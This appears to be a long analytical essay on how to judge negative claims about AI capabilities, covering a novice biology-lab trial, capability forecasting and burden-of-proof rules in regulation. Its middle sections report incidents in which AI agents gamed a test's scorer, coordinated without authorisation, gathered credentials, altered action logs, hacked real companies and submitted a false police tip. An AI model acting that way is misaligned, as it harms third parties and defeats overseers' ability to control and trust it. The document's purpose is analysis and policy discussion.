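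The prior is also a judgement, and choosing a neutral one is a poor way to avoid making it. After 100 failures, two standard "uninformative" priors give different average estimates of the success rate, about 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend using all the available information and warn that deliberately cautious bounds may lead to worse decisions later. For an AI model, that information includes its scores on easier versions of the task and what its predecessors could do. If the previous model narrowly failed and the new one is better at everything else, a prior as low as 10 per cent would be hard to defend.

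## Evidence from human trials and from systems in use

Turning a test score into a claim about the world requires guesses about miss rates and priors. Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by giving people a model and seeing whether they complete the task, or by studying what models have done to real systems.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial of this kind supported a negative claim. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that resembles making a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the techniques, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

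All participants first had four hours of training in using language models. From late June to late August 2025, they worked independently in a real laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. Staff taught them only safety, and they had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

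The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. For the main outcome, the ratio between the groups was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models may therefore have done anything from cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

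The secondary results mostly favoured the models. The group that had them did better on four of the five tasks in the trial, grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals have the same upper end by coincidence.)

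The trial was less sensitive than the researchers had planned. They had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the group with models to finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Someone who had seen a 50 per cent chance that the models doubled a novice's odds should still put it at about 40 per cent if they knew only that the result was not significant. They could lower that estimate somewhat because the group with models did slightly worse.

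The trial is much better evidence against a large effect. Even at the top of the interval, only about one novice in six would have completed the core tasks with a model's help. This is useful because some of these models had matched or beaten experts on written biology tests.

The participants' records suggest why the models helped so little. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors a beginner could not easily spot. Two fifths of the group with models never uploaded an image to one, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, the people with models came to see them as less helpful, while the people without them grew more convinced that they were missing out.

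A trained biologist would catch many of those errors, so the trial provides very little evidence about expert users, who matter most for Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. It is also weak evidence about later models. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill with them will improve. On the other hand, the trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, so a novice working alone would face obstacles that the participants did not.

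### The Hugging Face intrusion

A single incident can refute the claim that models never do something. A lack of reported incidents is weaker evidence for that claim, because incidents can go unnoticed.

The intrusion into Hugging Face, which Ball and Newport both discuss, took a while to notice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to May, when agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving one another messages in a shared software store. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the people who handled the store's crash in July did not know what it meant. They rebuilt the store, which wiped the messages, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. By 11 July they were running code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm. By then the agents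 had taken credentials and a limited amount of private data.

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, and many of them were stuck. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The reason they gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They also tried to fake or alter records of their actions, but rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

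According to OpenAI, most of the agents had already got the right answers by cheating and wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they got them. The attack on Hugging Face therefore gained these agents nothing.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It blamed the agents' habit of cheating for reward, their persistence at impossible tasks, their unauthorised communication and their readiness to adopt one another's goals. It also admitted it had not applied its usual safeguards to these tests.

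### Anthropic's changing account

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that three models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected.

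| Model | What it did | When there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised this and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's systems | Persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation |
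| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Stopped |

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. It wrote that the models had believed they were in a simulation, arguably with good reason.

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew much of that account. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and regretted using what Claude had written to make strong claims about what it believed.

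Anthropic still found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task. This is itself a negative claim, and the evidence for it is decent but not conclusive. Besides reading the models' reasoning, the researchers changed the evidence and looked at activations. But the reasoning had already misled them once. Anthropic also tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and these missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's talk of a simulation as true.

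In August Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its first scan for incidents had overlooked, and among them was a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found all four known incidents but nothing else as severe. Finding the known incidents again is a good check on the method, but four is a small sample. By the zero-failure bound, the scan could still miss up to 53 per cent of such incidents.

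Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed behaviour this bad. None of its cybersecurity exercises had both given mixed signals about whether the target was real and set a task with no permitted solution. When its researchers built an exercise that did both, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Before these incidents, a claim that Mythos 5 did not behave this way would have rested on tests that did not combine these two conditions.

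The UK AI Security Institute ran the test in which Mythos 5 invented identities to deceive a software maintainer, and had deliberately connected the model to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. A tester who stopped after five runs would have had about a 31 per cent chance of not seeing any such actions.

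### Smaller incidents on real websites

The models in those cases had at least been told to hack something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes milder behaviour on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the break-ins.

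Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the model's instructions prohibited logins, purchases and anything destructive, but did not mention forms. The tip went to spam and nobody investigated it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

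Haiku 4.5 did its task, which was to make up something to do on the page, so it would be odd to say it wanted to mislead the police.

These companies' disclosures are only part of the record. METR has counted 44 incidents in which a big developer's agent defied its users' wishes, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

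### Recklessness or agency

Anthropic thinks that in the break-ins the models were pursuing the tasks people had given them and gave too little weight to the damage. Many sceptics would accept this reading. In *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Chan quotes an expert, Gan, who thinks nobody should be surprised when an AI that has a goal and can choose its own means goes beyond what people intended. Newport describes the technology behind the Hugging Face attack as relatively common, and blames OpenAI for adding dangerous features and removing restrictions. A reader of his post went further and wrote that an AI has only as much agency as people put into its script.

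Instructions and setting made a large difference to how models behaved. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt.

On the other reading, the models showed the agency that critics had said they lacked. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, writes that OpenAI's agents "conspired with one another". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that OpenAI is wrong to treat its problem as mostly prosaic. Much in OpenAI's own account supports this reading. The agents divided up the work, traded expertise and waited when one asked the others to hold off. Some stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access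 and credentials for the group. One of them wrote, "We've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Others refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

The first reading explains more of the evidence, including the agents' obsession with the scorer, but it needs a correction for the agents that drifted. They picked up the aim of collecting credentials for a group from other agents, not from anyone at OpenAI or from a will to survive. Neither the claim that models have only the goals people give them nor the reader's remark about scripts allows for this. The aim fits Hinton's argument about subgoals, since access and credentials are useful for almost any task.

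The disagreement is also partly about the word "agency". The Hugging Face agents clearly had agency in the weak sense of steering towards a target, but nothing in these incidents suggests that they met Barandiaran and Almendros's stricter conditions.

The harm was the same whether Mythos 5 was a reckless tool or an agent with its own aims: Hugging Face lost data, the malicious package ran on 15 systems, and the security company had to deal with the intrusion. The necessity premise, that a system must have its own goals before it can harm people, is therefore false for this kind of harm.

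The incidents are much weaker evidence about a takeover. Anthropic reported that none of the models in its July incidents had copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape, and OpenAI's agents broke into a company for a test score. Someone could still hold that only a system with lasting goals of its own would try to take control from people permanently. The incidents do not contradict this narrower necessity premise, mostly because they were not a test of it.

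### How quickly a finding expires

In August 2025, OpenAI's modified version of gpt-oss completed none of its simulated network attacks without hints. Eleven months later, a stronger OpenAI model was inside a real company's network. The finding is still true of gpt-oss, but as a claim about AI in general it was badly wrong in less than a year.

The Remote Labor Index shows the speed of change more systematically. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to test AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent's score is the share of projects in which its result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent, so it was fair to say that AI agents could not do this work. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

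Those two scores give a rough idea of how long a margin of safety lasts. Scores can't rise above 100 per cent, so it is better to work with the logarithm of the odds, which rose by about 0.25 a month. If s is the best score today, c is the score that would cause concern and r is the monthly rise, the time left in months is

t = [ln(c / (1 − c)) − ln(s / (1 − s))] / r

Suppose the worrying score is 20 per cent:

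| Best score at the time of the test | Months until the best score reaches 20% |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | About 9 |
| 10% | About 3 |
| 15% | Between 1 and 2 |

This is only an illustration, because it draws a line through two points and models improve in jumps. Dangerous skills may also improve faster or slower than freelance work. But it shows why the AI Security Institute wants less confidence in results near a threshold. Models scoring 2.5 per cent and 15 per cent both fail the test, but the next release of the model at 15 per cent might pass.

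A finding about a single model can hold for longer because the model's parameters don't change, although better tools and more skilful users can still overturn it. It doesn't carry over to other models of the same period. In the same November results, Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier, scored about 21 per cent.

How long the biology result stays valid depends on why the novices failed. Wrong DNA sequences are errors in the models' answers, which developers can fix within a release or two. Poor manual technique and inexperience in recognizing healthy cells are harder to correct through text, so that part of the finding may hold for longer. It could still become outdated if models learn to coach people over video or laboratories automate the manual work.

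Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs on 22 August 2025 and published it the following February, when the newest model in it was six months old. Repeating eight weeks of laboratory work for every release would be impractical. A much quicker approach would be to check whether each new model still gives the wrong sequences and materials that held the novices back, and to run another trial when a model no longer does.

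## Who should have to prove what

Somebody has to decide whether to release a model even when the tests are inconclusive or out of date. A burden of proof is a rule for such cases that sets who must supply evidence, how strong it must be, and what happens if they don't supply it.

Suppose a model fails all 50 attempts at a dangerous task, and everyone agrees that a success rate above 1 per cent would be unacceptable. Those failures don't show whether the model's rate is above or below 1 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that it is below would take 299 failures in a row. The developer may therefore release the model if critics bear the burden of proof, but has to wait if it bears the burden itself.

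### Proof from whoever asserts a risk

Scientists usually expect evidence from whoever says that something exists. A good reason to apply this to AI risks is that people can imagine dangers much faster than anyone can investigate them, and a developer who had to disprove them all would never release anything. Gefter relied on the same expectation when she wrote that AI systems show no evidence of having their own goals.

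In the study of animal minds, a version of this caution is known as Morgan's canon. The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote in 1894 that researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. Morgan had watched his terrier learn to open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog first did this by accident and only gradually learned to repeat it, but a visitor who saw only the result might have thought it understood latches. Someone who applies the canon to a language model will say that it wrote a blackmail email because such emails are common in stories, unless the evidence requires something more.

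The philosopher Elliott Sober has argued that Morgan's canon is not a neutral default. Researchers can credit an animal with a faculty it lacks or deny it one it has, and a rule that guards against the first mistake makes the second more likely. He also doubts that simplicity favours explaining behaviour by a lower mental faculty. If people and chimpanzees do the same thing, a single mechanism inherited from a common ancestor may be a simpler explanation than two separate ones. Language models share no ancestor with us, so that argument doesn't apply to them, but guarding against overestimating their faculties still makes underestimating them more likely. Sober proposes testing the rival explanations against each other.

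Cameron Buckner, also a philosopher, argues that people who apply the canon compare animals with an idealised human reasoner and forget how much people do by habit and association. He recommends David Hume's rule that when people and animals do the same thing, we should explain it in the same way. He has extended his criticism to comparisons between people and machines. A model that makes its first mistake at move 40 of the Tower of Hanoi looks poor beside an ideal reasoner, but perhaps less so beside a person reciting the moves without a board.

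Even if both philosophers were wrong, Morgan's canon would still be a rule about what to believe. A researcher who isn't sure whether a model has goals can leave the question open, but a company with a finished model has to release it or hold it back.

Putting the whole burden of proof on critics also has a practical problem, because developers usually control the evidence critics would need. The best evidence of a hidden capability comes from fine-tuning a model, removing its refusals or examining its activations, and for most commercial models only the developer can do these things.

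### Proof of safety from the developer

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes the opposite rule. Regulators would list the kinds of catastrophe that concern them and set a maximum acceptable probability for each. A developer would then have to show that its work keeps the risks below those limits. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for a widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock.

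The idea that developers should have to show their systems are safe comes from industries where accidents can kill many people. Designers of American nuclear reactors, for example, must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) describes the same default for safety cases, in which reviewers assume that a system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Safety cases spread after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, when critics argued that following fixed design rules did not make companies think about all the ways their systems could fail.

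This rule gives the work to the party that has the model, the money and the specialists. It also discourages companies from relying on the fact that no catastrophe has happened yet. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the 1986 Challenger space shuttle explosion. Earlier flights had survived damage that the design did not anticipate, but Feynman thought this did not guarantee that the next flight would be safe unless engineers completely understood the damage. An AI company whose agents have attacked other companies' computers without causing a catastrophe is in a similar position.

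It is unclear whether anyone can meet the standard. Wasil and colleagues don't specify a period for their limits. A risk of 1 in 100,000 per year adds up to about 0.01 per cent over ten years, but the same risk per day adds up to about 3.6 per cent. With either period, a developer also has to allow for mistakes in its own reasoning. If there is a 1 per cent chance that its safety case contains a serious error, and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in that event, the error alone contributes a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the limit.

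*Taking control* (2023), a set of proposals for preventing extinction, would prohibit AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer had affirmative evidence of safety. It also acknowledges that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety. The requirement would therefore ban development above that threshold until someone finds a method. A ban may be the right policy, but its supporters should defend it as a ban and not present it as a requirement for evidence.

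Barnett and Thiergart would give tests a more limited role because they think tests cannot show what a model is unable to do. They would require the developer to act, at the latest, when a test gives a dangerous result, and would not accept a harmless result as permission to wait.

Developers can offer evidence other than a model's failure on tests. Wasil and colleagues list evidence from inside models and from how developers trained them, along with security, safety culture and emergency planning. They also suggest that regulators could check methods for examining models' internals by giving a developer 100 models that behave identically on the test inputs, an unknown number of which follow instructions only when there are signs that somebody is watching. The developer would have to pick out the deceptive ones by examining the models' internals. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues knew of no interpretability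 finding that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

Buhl and colleagues sketch how a safety case could handle persistence. Their hypothetical developer adds a margin for the improvements it expects from a year of better prompts and harnesses, and from further training that uses over 10 per cent of the computation spent on pretraining. Once improvements exceed that margin, the case expires and the developer has to write a new one. This is much better than a claim of inability with no end date, although the developer still has to guess how much a year's improvements will add.

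Even in established industries, critics say safety cases create false assurance because good ones are very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. Reviewers therefore need to be able to find what the developer missed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which also puts the burden on developers, says governments will have to build the expertise to check companies' claims.

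### A standard that depends on the stakes

A third approach asks for stronger evidence when a mistake would do more damage. Let p be the remaining chance that the model has a dangerous capability, H the expected harm if it does and the developer adds no safeguards, and C the cost of safeguards that prevent the harm. Safeguards are worthwhile if

p × H > C

Suppose safeguards cost 1 and the harm costs 10. After the failed test with a 30 per cent miss rate described earlier, the remaining chance was 23 per cent, so the expected harm is 2.3 and the safeguards are worth having. After the better test the chance was 2 per cent, the expected harm is 0.2, and they are not. The answer changes as the harm grows:

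| Harm, if safeguards cost 1 | Chance above which safeguards pay | Expected harm at 23% | Expected harm at 2% | Reference models needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2.3 | 0.2 | 26 |
| 100 | 1% | 23 | 2 | 296 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 230 | 20 | 2,992 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 230,000 | 20,000 | About 3 million |

With a harm of 100, even the better test no longer justifies leaving the safeguards out. The last column gives the number of models known to have the capability that testers would have to check, finding it in every one, to justify doing so. It assumes a 50 per cent chance of the capability before the test and uses the 95 per cent bound on the miss rate. Testers could perhaps build 26 such models, but nobody will build 3 million.

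The standard should also vary with what the evidence is supposed to justify. If withdrawing the model costs 5 and the harm is 10, withdrawal is worthwhile only if the chance of the capability is above 50 per cent. A 23 per cent chance would then justify requiring safeguards but not withdrawal. Less effective safeguards require a higher chance to justify them. If they prevent only 40 per cent of the harm, then at a 23 per cent chance they prevent an expected harm of 0.92, slightly less than they cost. A developer could reasonably use this to argue against an ineffective filter, but the developer would also be showing that its model is hard to make safe.

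The precautionary safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI added to Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent in 2025 fit this approach.

Companies should not choose the value of H by themselves, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a developer expects to bear only 5 per cent of a harm of 10, through lawsuits and lost customers. If the chance of that harm is 23 per cent, the developer's expected loss is 0.115, so it saves money by leaving out safeguards that cost 1, even though society's expected loss is 2.3.

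The formula stops being useful if the harm has no upper limit. Some people regard human extinction as infinitely bad because it would prevent every future generation. Then p × H exceeds any finite cost as long as p is above zero, and no finite number of failed tests can bring p to zero. Such a rule would prohibit even GPT-2. It would also give no clear advice, since withholding a model could carry a tiny chance of infinite cost too, for instance if the model would have helped stop a pandemic that causes extinction.

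One answer is to treat extinction as extremely but finitely bad, which makes the standard very demanding and leaves people to argue about the value assigned to extinction. Another is to stop multiplying probability by harm and set a fixed limit on the probability, as regulators do for reactors. Such a limit can be related to dangers people already live with. For example, the American nuclear regulator's goal is to limit the risk of fatal reactor accidents to 0.1 per cent of certain other risks to the population, which is easy to misread as a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident. Fixed limits seem more practical for the worst harms, because a developer can at least try to meet one. But choosing the limit is a political decision, and developers should not choose either the limit or H on their own.

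### What people who say a model schemes have to show

Critics also have a burden of proof when they make a positive claim. Anyone who reports as a finding that a model schemes should have ruled out more ordinary explanations, using the kind of controls that researchers who attributed language to apes often neglected. In the shutdown dispute, for example, the apparent self-preservation largely disappeared once the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority.

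Companies can also make positive claims in their own defence. Anthropic said that its models had believed they were in a simulation, a claim about their state of mind that excused them. Experiments later led Anthropic to withdraw the claim, and the company had needed those experiments before making it.

But taking precautions doesn't require proof that a model schemes. A 10 per cent chance of scheming would be far too low to publish the claim as a finding, but if the harm were 100 times the cost of safeguards, it would be ten times the probability needed to justify them. Someone who asks for a reliable off switch therefore has to defend an estimate of risk and cost, but doesn't have to prove that the model schemes.

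### What existing rules require

Current rules mostly require developers to explain how they judged a model to be safe, rather than to convince anyone else that it is.

| Rule | Who must show what | To whom | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer must show that serious risks are acceptable, using tests that try hard to bring out dangerous abilities | The European Commission's AI Office | The developer should not go ahead, and the Commission can impose fines or restrict the model under the AI Act |
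| California's SB 53 | The developer must publish its safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments | The public and the state | The attorney general can seek fines, but the model can stay on sale |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | The public and the state | The state can seek fines |
| White House commitments | The company must hire an outside auditor and set internal standards | The auditor and a committee of its own board | It breaks a promise but no law |
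| Anthropic's draft bill | The government must show an imminent catastrophic risk before it can block a model | A federal court | The court leaves the model in use |

The European code, published in July 2025, deals most directly with tests that a model fails. Companies that sign it agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation that reduces the chance of missing an ability or of the model underperforming on purpose, and that matches what realistic attackers could do. They may have to fine-tune the model and give it tools, so a low score from a model that merely refused to answer should be treated as weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must find another way to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. The code's main weakness is that each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

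California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). It punishes false statements and broken promises rather than weak evidence, so a company that honestly described a poor test could probably comply. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published under the law, explains how the company sorts models into capability tiers and how it assesses the risks of cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, AI sabotage, and loss of control. Readers can use the framework to check whether a claim such as "below the threshold" follows from the company's own method, but the state does not have to approve that method.

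New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The legislature's version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law, which emphasizes publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. Even the earlier version would not have fully reversed the burden of proof, because the state would have had to enforce it, but it would have regulated the danger of the model itself as well as the company's paperwork.

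The White House commitments are the newest. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire outside auditors, form internal safety teams and produce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also promised minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The commitments set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring them by signing a contract before anyone had examined a model.

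An auditor's independence also depends on who pays. In an October letter to California's governor, Anthropic proposed that companies pay into a state-run fund, which would pay the auditors (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*). Separately, it proposed that independent evaluators report risks to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to stop a model's release, its use inside the company, or further work on it if there seemed to be a near-term risk of catastrophe. In its own letter, OpenAI supported in-house auditors and shutdown controls, but not court orders to block models.

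### Anthropic's draft bill

A draft federal bill that leaked in October 2026 puts the heaviest burden of proof on the government. The draft does not mention Anthropic, but the company confirmed circulating it, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). To block a model, the government would have to show an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Rijo reports that outside evaluators would assess the most powerful models every 180 days, and that one court in Washington could suspend a model for an initial 45 days.

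Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed argument, separate from the evaluators' findings, and that the court would defer to neither the department nor the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the AI safety advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. This is like telling the court to weigh C but not p × H in the formula above, although the government would still have to prove a serious risk first.

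Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. He compared it with existing emergency powers for workplace and chemical dangers, and agreed that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that mistakes with AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards. He noted that even under workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary order without notifying the company.

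Cimino is right that a court should require good evidence before it takes a product away from its users, especially as officials who dislike a company could abuse this power to punish it. But the draft would handle negative capability claims badly. A regulator who doubted a close call, such as Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 lacked the CB-2 capability, could hardly prove that a catastrophe was imminent, because nobody would know what the model could do. The regulator might also get most of its information from an evaluator chosen by the company. Under the draft, evaluators need no licence and can certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits.

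A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set national standards for independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic has said it will revise its draft's restrictions on state laws, which would have stopped states from suspending models because of catastrophic risk.

Anthropic had already published a better way to deal with missing evidence. One of the enforcement options in its Advanced AI Framework, released in June, would let a government agency act if a developer had not published a required evaluation, or if the evaluator had lacked independence, time or access (Anthropic, 2026). The agency could fine the developer, or stop it from deploying further models until the developer corrected the problem, without having to prove that the model was dangerous. The framework also suggests protecting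 companies from political interference by allowing the agency to act only on listed violations and requiring it to hold models of equal capability to the same standard.
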